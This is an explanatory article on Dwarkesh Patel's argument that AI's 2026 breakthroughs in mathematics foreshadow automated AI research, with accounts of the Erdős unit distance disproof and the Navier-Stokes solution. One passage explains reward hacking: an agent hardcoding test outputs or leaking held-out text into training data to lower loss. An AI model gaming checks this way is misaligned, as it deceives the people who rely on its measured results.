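# Dwarkesh Patel's analogy between AI progress in mathematics and the automation of AI research

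## What Patel argues

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. It includes coming up with ideas, writing code, preparing data, and running and analyzing experiments, and until recently people did nearly all of it. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, some decades old, and a debate began over what this implies for AI research. If AI can do this research, AI progress may start to speed itself up.

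Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, and the co-author of *The Scaling Era* (2025), an oral history of the field. On 13 November 2026, he argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI's sudden success in mathematics is a preview of what will happen to AI research. He credits Max Farrens (his general manager), Gabe Fried and Thomas Larsen with working with him on much of the research and writing. Larsen also helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years, so the essay is not wholly independent of the *AI 2027* group's forecasts.

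Patel expects AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that superintelligence would follow soon after, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

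He was one of many people who revised their dates that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes these revisions to a report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, on the pace of research at the AI company Anthropic. Patel's date is not the earliest. According to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), the *AI 2027* group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

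### A change of mind

In June 2025, Patel published an essay titled *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.) His reason was that language models do not learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays, and he graded the models five out of ten at tasks that should have suited them perfectly. A human editor improves by noticing mistakes, but a model's abilities are fixed by training, and it loses whatever it picked up in a session when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes. He gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from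 start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032.

Patel's timeline has shifted by fewer years between that essay and the new one than the titles suggest. In 2025 he already called superintelligence in 2028 plausible. He also thought that once models could learn on the job, their copies would pool what each had learned across the economy, and that this alone might produce something like a superintelligence. His view of how AI will get there has changed more. In 2025 he thought learning on the job had to be solved first, and he expected algorithmic progress to be slow. By his count, the training method behind the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, took two years to arrive after GPT-4, even though it looked simple in hindsight. He also expected the easy algorithmic gains to run out. In the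 2026 essay he says AI research has plenty of easy gains left. The two views are compatible if an AI that works tirelessly and knows every neighbouring field can find gains that human researchers cannot, which is roughly what Patel now thinks.

Two readers made the later argument to him in comments on the 2025 essay. A writer of *AI 2027* replied that automated coding would speed up algorithmic progress, so an innovation due in 2032 at the normal pace would come years sooner. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to be fully automated before models matched the best humans at learning on the job.

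Patel was still unpersuaded that December. In *What are we scaling?*, the opening part of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this way of training would have no future if a humanlike learner were close. By September 2026 he was discussing how close AI was to improving itself with John Schulman and two other researchers on the podcast, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Six days later, in *Noam Brown* (2026), he asked the researcher Noam Brown what the explosion in mathematics implied for the automation of AI research.

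Patel stands by his earlier diagnosis. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a recorded conversation with Farrens from 24 November, Patel (2026) says that current systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but cannot do his video editor's job. However, he no longer assumes that AI must learn the way an employee does before it can transform AI research.

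### The six premises

Patel does not number his steps. Set out in order, with some of the later ones filled in from the November conversation, they are these:

1. AI went from failing at addition to solving famous open problems in about three years.
2. It did so without the ability to pose deep questions or found new fields.
3. Solving well-scoped problems, where the goal is fixed in advance and the solution is recognisable when it appears, is worth more to AI research than to mathematics.
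4. AI research has good verifiable proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly.
5. Gains in AI research yield generally more capable AI.
6. Automating AI research would therefore compress years of progress into one.

Premises 1 to 3 form the analogy, with two statements about mathematics and a comparison that extends them to AI research. Premises 4 to 6 are independent claims that need evidence other than AI's success at proving theorems. Premise 4 is especially important because it determines whether AI research offers the conditions under which AI did so well in mathematics.

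### Why mathematics went first

Patel traces the history behind premise 1 through yearly milestones. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problem from a high-school competition. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and then the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers at once, each on a prominent open problem. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) called this arguably the greatest event in the history of mathematics. These milestones come from different tests and different models, so they do not give a rate that can be extrapolated, but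 three years is a very short time for this much progress.

Much of the explanation is that machines can easily check mathematics. A verifiable domain is a field in which someone can check a proposed answer reliably, ideally by machine. For example, finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, and the result does not depend on who does it. The quality of a podcast clip is harder to check, since two editors may disagree and the audience may disagree with both.

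Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses checks of this kind to train models. A developer gives the model a problem, and the model writes, say, sixteen attempts. A program marks each attempt 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. In a common version, each attempt's weight is its mark minus the group's average. If four of the sixteen pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all sixteen fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers look for problems the model can solve only some of the time. Nobody has to write a good solution or read the bad ones, so the developer can repeat this with an enormous number of problems.

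The same check is also useful after training, when someone wants the answer to one hard problem. Suppose a model succeeds on one try in a hundred. Over 500 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, which is more than 99 per cent, and the check identifies any correct answer. Without a check, the user has 500 answers, about five of them right, and no way to tell which. The solutions found this way can also serve as training material, and the retrained model then needs fewer tries.

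The check has to be reliable as well as easy to run, and harder problems need a more reliable check. If only one try in a thousand succeeds and the check wrongly passes one bad answer in a hundred, the wrong answers that pass will outnumber the right ones by about ten to one.

Mathematicians can check proofs unusually reliably with Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. To show in Lean that two even numbers *a* and *b* have an even sum, the user supplies whole numbers *m* and *n* with *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, and then derives *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*). People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they meant, but they don't have to follow the argument, so a proof can be far longer than anyone could read. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis,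 a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No referee could have compared the two versions line by line, but Lean can check the shorter one from scratch.

### From mathematics to AI research

Premise 2 began as an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that AI is automating proof while showing very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this observation but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought such problems required them, but Patel needs premise 3 to show that other kinds of research can also be done without them.

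Patel defends premise 3 by arguing that the two fields have different goals. Mathematicians want to understand mathematical ideas, he says, and settling a long list of conjectures is only a means to that. He considers the invention of group theory or the Cartesian grid far more important than knowing exactly how many pairs of points, among *n* points in the plane, can lie one unit apart. AI companies, by contrast, want a recipe that makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they will use one that works whether or not anyone can explain it. Patel adds that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) has needed little new theory in its fifteen years of rapid progress. In AI research, the equivalent of grinding through random conjectures would be grinding through possible changes to the recipe, and any change that worked would be immediately valuable.

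Patel also thinks much of AI research rewards persistence and connecting ideas from distant fields, which is how current AI does well in mathematics. His main example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years sooner.

Premise 3 concerns the value of the work, not whether AI can do it. A company would gain a great deal from a machine that tries many training recipes, but only if the machine can tell a good recipe from a bad one. Premise 4 has to cover that ability, and this is where AI research differs from mathematics. A mathematician whose proof passes in Lean has what they asked for, but a good test score only makes it probable that a model is what the company wanted.

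The danger in that gap is Goodharting, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The term comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, and researchers call it reward hacking when a model does it in training. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass may write a program that returns the expected answers for the test's inputs and is useless for all others. In AI research, an agent might be told to lower a model's held-out loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text kept out of its training data. The agent could let copies of that text slip into the training data, which would lower the loss without making the model more capable.

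Cindy Wu raised this problem on X after the essay appeared. She wrote that someone has to define a metric before anyone can improve on it, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into formal ones that a model cannot game. On her account, Patel had skipped the hard part. Patel answered with a list of measures. He said held-out loss is the basis of progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He also proposed timing how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, counting the open mathematical problems it can solve, and testing how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

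These measures would be hard to fake all at once, which answers part of Wu's complaint. They are also much more expensive than a check in Lean. Held-out loss is quick to compute once a model exists, but testing a new training recipe this way requires training a model with it first. The general-relativity test would need a model trained from scratch on a restricted set of texts. Patel's list shows that AI research has measures worth improving on, but it leaves open how many attempts a company can afford to measure. The calculations above assumed hundreds of attempts per problem.

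### From better research to superintelligence

An AI that excelled only at AI research would not be a superintelligence in Patel's sense. Premise 5 is meant to close that gap, and Patel supports it with historical examples. Researchers built the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting text in general and at generating images. Developers debugged reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding, and people now use those models across many fields. Patel also compares GPT-3 with GPT-6. Both are narrow by human standards, yet the later model is far better at practically everything. He argues that this is because intelligence is general, so a real improvement in how a system learns will improve its results on many measures at once.

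Several writers accept much of the argument up to this point but go no further. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, wrote a month before Patel's essay that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large training systems. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models different in kind. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings, points out that evidence of faster AI research is no evidence about the step from an automated researcher to a system that beats experts in every field. People with longer timelines typically expect that step to have to wait for things outside the laboratory, such as data from fields where nobody has collected it. The rapid progress in mathematics cannot settle this disagreement either. Patel's examples are some evidence for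 his view, since in each a gain made for one task spread to others. But the spread also depended on people gathering data and adapting the method to the new use, which his critics expect to be slow.

Premise 6 adds a claim about speed. It relies on the idea of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularized the term "recursive self-improvement".

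The loop accelerates only if research gets faster more quickly than it gets harder. Suppose the first advance takes a year and each advance doubles the speed of research. If all advances are equally difficult, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of them fit within two years. If each advance is instead twice as hard as the one before, the doubled speed only cancels the doubled difficulty, and every advance takes a year. Which of these is closer to the truth for AI research is an empirical question, and a record of solved conjectures does not bear on it.

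In his version of premise 6, Patel expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-6, from 2026. Within a year of a model such as GPT-7 or GPT-8, AI systems would be as generally capable as people, and would soon surpass them. The philosopher Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that such claims combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can accept premise 5 as a claim about where AI is heading, reject premise 6, and expect Patel's superintelligence decades after 2030.

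As evidence that the loop has begun, Patel cites METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled within a year, along with figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own use of AI. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures measure how much work the companies hand to AI, which is weak evidence of how much more research they produced. A researcher who spends seven times as much on agents may get much less than seven times as much done, particularly if the experiments still have to wait for the same computers.

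## The unit distance conjecture and other Erdős problems

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie one unit apart. Patel uses this unit distance problem as his example of a question whose answer matters less than a new theory would. The problem was the first famous open problem that an AI system solved without human help. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's conjectured answer.

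### Counting unit distances

Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, so all three pairs are at distance 1. Four points make six pairs, but at most five can be at distance 1, because four points in a plane cannot all be equally far from one another. Two such triangles that share a side reach this maximum. A regular hexagon with sides of length 1, together with its centre, gives 12 unit pairs among seven points. The general problem is to determine how fast the maximum number of unit pairs grows when the number of points, *n*, is large.

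A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 unit pairs. A square grid has about 2*n*, since each point inside it has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős got more unit pairs from the grid by rescaling it so that a distance that occurs more often becomes 1. For example, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 5: four along its row and column, and eight reached by moves such as three across and four up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns those distances into 1 and raises the count to about 6*n*. Shrinking it by √65 instead gives about 8*n*, since that distance occurs 16 times around each such point.

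With the best distance for each size of grid, the count grows like *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> for some constant *C*. The count outgrows every fixed multiple of *n*, but because *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero, it eventually falls behind *n* to any fixed power above 1, such as *n*<sup>1.001</sup>. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

Erdős could prove only a much weaker limit, of order *n*<sup>3/2</sup>. This follows because two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so no two points can share more than two neighbours at unit distance. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the limit to order *n*<sup>4/3</sup>, which was still the best known when OpenAI's model worked on the problem.

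The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n* there are arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> unit pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Any such δ is enough to refute the conjecture. The proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. The improvement is in the rate of growth and does not apply to small sets of points. Even 2*n* is larger than *n*<sup>1.014</sup> until *n* passes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

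### How the counterexample works

The proof connects discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and lines, to algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factor in systems larger than the whole numbers. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shortened version of the proof and comments from each of the paper's nine mathematicians.

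It begins by treating the points of Erdős's grid as complex numbers. A point *a* across and *b* up stands for *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers the Gaussian integers. The distance between two points is the absolute value of the difference between their numbers, so a set has many unit pairs if many of its differences have absolute value 1.

In the grid shrunk by five, one such difference is (3 + 4*i*)/5. It exists because the prime 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) among the Gaussian integers, and dividing the first factor by the second gives this number. Other primes, such as 13 and 17, split in the same way, and each multiplies the number of differences with absolute value 1. Each also makes the denominators larger, which requires a finer grid with more points. Erdős's construction keeps adding primes, and the number of pairs at distance 1 grows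 only slightly faster than the number of points.

The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and enlarged the number system. A number field is a system made by adding the roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures how much larger it is than the fractions. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2, where a prime splits into at most two factors. In a field of degree 2*f*, one prime can split into 2*f* factors, which form *f* mirror-image pairs. Each pair offers *k* + 1 options independently of the others, so one prime gives (*k* + 1)<sup>*f*</sup> combinations, and the denominator doesn't grow with *f*. The model used several primes, but the shortened proof needs only one, such as 101.

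However, many of these combinations do not correspond to actual numbers, because unique factorization can break down in larger number systems. The class number measures how badly it breaks down. The combinations fall into that many classes, so at least one class contains the average share or more. Comparing the combinations within that class produces actual numbers with absolute value 1. The count of these numbers is at least (*k* + 1)<sup>*f*</sup> divided by the class number.

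This helps only if the class number does not grow too fast as the degree rises. Golod and Shafarevich had long ago shown how to build infinite towers of number fields, each inside the next, in which the relevant quantities grow no faster than a constant raised to the power *f*. A large enough *k* then outweighs that constant.

The last step is to return to the plane. A number in one of these fields has *f* complex coordinates, one for each pair of ways of placing the field inside the complex numbers. The proof uses a type of field in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. From a suitable grid, it takes every number whose coordinates all lie within a fixed radius, and keeps only one coordinate, the same one for each number. This gives a set of distinct points in the plane and preserves the unit distances.

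The number of points is at most *A*<sup>*f*</sup> and the number of unit pairs is at least half of *B*<sup>*f*</sup>, where *A* and *B* are constants with *B* > *A*. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the number of unit pairs would grow like the number of points raised to the power log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02. The constants in the shortened proof are far less favourable and give a δ of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>.

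### What people contributed

Most of the ideas, including the towers, had already been published. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes, and other number theorists had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Mathematicians had also used such towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres, but applying them to distances in the plane was new.

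Some people had come close. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from a changing family of number fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found the idea frightening, because such calculations are hard to control and often fail. Sawin explains in Alon and colleagues why an expert might have given up even earlier. Replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field gives Erdős's bound again, so that calculation offers no reason to expect a sequence of fields to do better.

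The model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. OpenAI's staff gave it the problem in a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced the mathematics in one attempt. Arul Shankar, who read the record of its reasoning, notes that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

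People then checked the proof, and OpenAI's researchers used another AI tool to improve the writing. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was soon convinced that the proof was correct. Sawin noticed that it needed only one prime, which removed the most delicate part of the argument. The result also led Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. That conjecture, also by Erdős, roughly states that a set of numbers cannot have both few distinct sums and few distinct products.

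Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group with their combined expertise, if asked to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. If she is right, the model's advantage was in trying something people could have done but hadn't.

### Search-and-match discovery

Earlier AI results on Erdős problems were much less impressive. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had found solutions other people had already published. This literature search was useful because the problems had still been listed as open.

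Over the following months AI systems did find new solutions. Before the unit distance result, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in an interview (*Terence Tao*) that AI had helped solve about 50 of some 1,100 Erdős problems. Almost all of the 50 had practically no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with some other published result.

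Patel calls this kind of work "search-and-match discovery". A model searches through techniques from many fields and tries them on a problem until one fits. This work takes persistence and wide knowledge, and a language model has far more of both than any one person. In October 2025, the search found existing answers. In early 2026, the model had to match a technique to a problem, but usually one that nobody had worked on seriously. The unit distance proof matched techniques from a distant field to a problem that, according to Noga Alon, every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about.

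Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, explains why people missed the disproof. A mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős kept endorsing, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to complete the disproof. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. A model that has learned the relevant theory and loses little by exploring an unlikely approach meets them far more easily.

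Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Suppose the hints take *k* bits and the expert then needs time *t*. Without the hints, the expert could try every possible string of *k* bits, so the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*. There are about a thousand strings of ten bits and about a trillion of forty. A persistent search can therefore find a proof that needs only a few short hints, but not one that needs many surprising ideas, unless the searcher is good at guessing which hints to try.

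Gowers thinks the unit distance proof needs rather few ideas. One is to look for a counterexample, and another, suggested by Sawin, is to use number fields of increasing degree. Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances would need many more. When he first heard the news, he thought the model had proved the unit distance conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

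Some of his co-authors rate the achievement more highly. Shankar credits the model with an original and ingenious idea, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. Gowers himself bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

### OpenAI's collections of results

Results from later in the year support his view. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published around 1 August, presents solutions or major progress on ten long-standing problems. Three of the results settle or disprove general claims about the structure of groups and of geometric bodies, several give new bounds in coding theory and computer science, and two resolve three more Erdős problems. The model also turned each argument into a Lean proof. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing, which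 Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, understood as the cost of each one.

The 722 papers that followed on 6 October covered 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that OpenAI presented 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Four days after the release, 42 per cent had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem had taken vastly more.

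The collection covers most broad areas of mathematics. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The obvious approach was to describe the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular logical form, which nobody could do. The model's proof does not need such a description. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, also selects a result closely related to the unit distance problem, which shows that any colouring of the plane with five colours gives some two points a unit apart the same colour.

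Only 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) are counterexamples, and by October most of the results were general proofs. This is relevant to Gowers's relief in May and to Patel's essay, in which he concedes that AI's progress has leaned towards tasks such as finding counterexamples.

Many of those proofs may still be products of search-and-match. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in the model's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as they could be. He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative. A proof can evidently reuse a known trick and still be creative, at least when nobody else had thought to use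 the trick there.

### Selection bias

A list of solved problems can give a false idea of how capable a model is. If a model solves 1.5 per cent of the problems it tries, a company that tries 1,000 can announce about 15 successes, but a mathematician who brings it a single problem will almost certainly not get a solution. Tao told Patel that the successes shared on social media looked amazing, but that systematic studies found a success rate of perhaps 1 or 2 per cent on any given problem. He knew of three attempts to run leading models on every Erdős problem, and none had yet produced another solution by AI alone.

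Litt raised a similar concern with Epoch AI, a research group that was preparing a benchmark of unsolved problems. He recalled an OpenAI paper that had taken about ten problems from conference proceedings and solved one. A benchmark fixed in advance would show how many problems a model had failed to solve. OpenAI had also taken a test of this kind in February, when it ran a model on all ten problems of a challenge called First Proof and published its attempts (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

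Willison noticed that the August collection did not include a count of failures. In a social media post, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that about 500 problems had been tried. For October, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports an official figure of about 4,000 problems that the company gave its model.

| Problems | Tried | Solved, at least in part | Success rate | Source |
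| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős problems, before May 2026 | Systematic sweeps | | 1–2% | Tao, in Patel |
| Conference problems | About 10 | 1 | About 10% | Litt, in Epoch AI |
| August collection | About 500 (rumour) | 10 | About 2% | theHigherGeometer |
| October collection | About 4,000 | 372 | About 9% | Leech and colleagues |

The October rate is about 6 per cent if only full solutions are counted. None of these rates measures AI's ability in mathematics as a whole, because each depends on who drew up the list of problems. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. Outsiders could not repeat the October test because OpenAI had not released the model. A count of solved problems also leaves out how often a model offers a convincing proof that is wrong, which worried Wood in May. Lean rules out errors in the proofs it has checked,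 but Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Still, the October figures make it hard to attribute the successes to luck. Most of the problems were prominent, and the 372 include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI systems drew up that list. Tao had compared AI models to machines that can jump two metres, released in the dark among cliffs of unknown height. They reach the top of every low wall and then stop, until a better model clears a few more. The pause he described was real, but it was little guide to what the next model could do. Litt's forecast failed in the same way. He had told Epoch AI that he expected AI to solve no Millennium Prize Problem on its own within ten years, but OpenAI's model had solved one before the October release.

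Selection bias also matters less to Patel's argument than to a mathematician with one favourite problem, because a low success rate is tolerable when attempts are cheap and easy to check. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for an average October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts for 372 results come to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is little for a problem that had resisted experts for decades. In AI research, the same 9 per cent success rate would mean about eleven attempts for every success. That would be cheap if a small experiment could show which attempt had worked, but very expensive if each attempt needed a full training run.

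Bias in which problems were available to solve is harder to correct for. Litt told Epoch AI that when AI solves a problem, it is partly a sign that the AI is capable and partly a sign that the problem was easy. He thinks most problems in mathematics get too little attention, since perhaps ten people know what the words in a given problem mean. A model that knows every field can do very well where so few people have looked. AI research has far more people and money looking for improvements, so it may have fewer overlooked ones left to find. But the unit distance problem also got plenty of attention, nearly all of it aimed at proving a false conjecture. AI researchers could share a mistaken belief just as easily, even though there are many of them.

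## An AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal AI systems had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. Patel writes that the system took 88 hours. The solution is his strongest example. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so the system's success can't be explained by their having neglected it.

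### What the problem asks

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a fluid, which they treat as continuous instead of following its molecules. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = ν∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side adds the friction between neighbouring pieces (ν measures the viscosity), the push of the pressure *p*, and any outside force *f*. A second equation, ∇ · *u* = 0, keeps the volume of each piece constant.

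The prize question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever. The alternative is a singularity, or "blow-up", in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at that moment. Viscosity counteracts blow-up by evening out differences in speed. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but nobody could show that they always stay smooth.

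Conservation of energy does not rule out a blow-up. Suppose a whirl shrinks to half its width while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit of volume quadruples, so its total energy halves. The whirl could repeat this endlessly, gaining speed while its energy shrinks. Viscosity does not obviously stop it either. Friction acts four times as fast on a whirl half as wide, but the whirl also turns four times as fast, so friction slows it by the same proportion per turn as before.

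Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem, which offers four statements to prove. According to statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. According to C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C concern fluid that fills all of space, and B and D concern a flow that repeats in space. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which shows that the equations can break down. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

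The hard part was keeping the force smooth. If any force were allowed, a mathematician could pick a velocity that becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force required to produce it. Normally that force would become infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

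### How the system found the proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new model since 28 August, and that it was already significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. On 1 September the staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones and a few other important problems.

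The staff used many agents, which are copies of the model that work on their own over many steps. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The staff divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier-Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others looked for a breakdown. The staff also set some easier problems, including whether flows with no outside force stay smooth under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff.

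Navier-Stokes now looked like the most promising of the big problems, so the staff moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. When further training produced a better model, they switched the agents to it. The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

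People steered this work much more than they did the unit distance proof, which a model produced in one attempt from the problem statement. They noticed that the Euler result was a useful intermediate step and decided where to use the computing power, though they did not supply the argument.

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean checks only the formal version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, and argues that a successful Lean check may therefore give no confidence in the written argument. The mismatch is a problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof. It matters less for establishing that the theorem is true, since any Lean proof of the right statement does that.

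### Many agents or one

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, explained the approach to Patel a week after the announcement. Reasoning models do better the longer they think, but longer thinking delays the answer. Several agents can do more thinking in the same time, just as a company gets more done by hiring more people. Brown said using several agents is less efficient than having one agent think for longer, because no single agent has all the information.

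According to OpenAI, the Navier-Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 40 tokens a second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed a century, so waiting for one agent was not practical.

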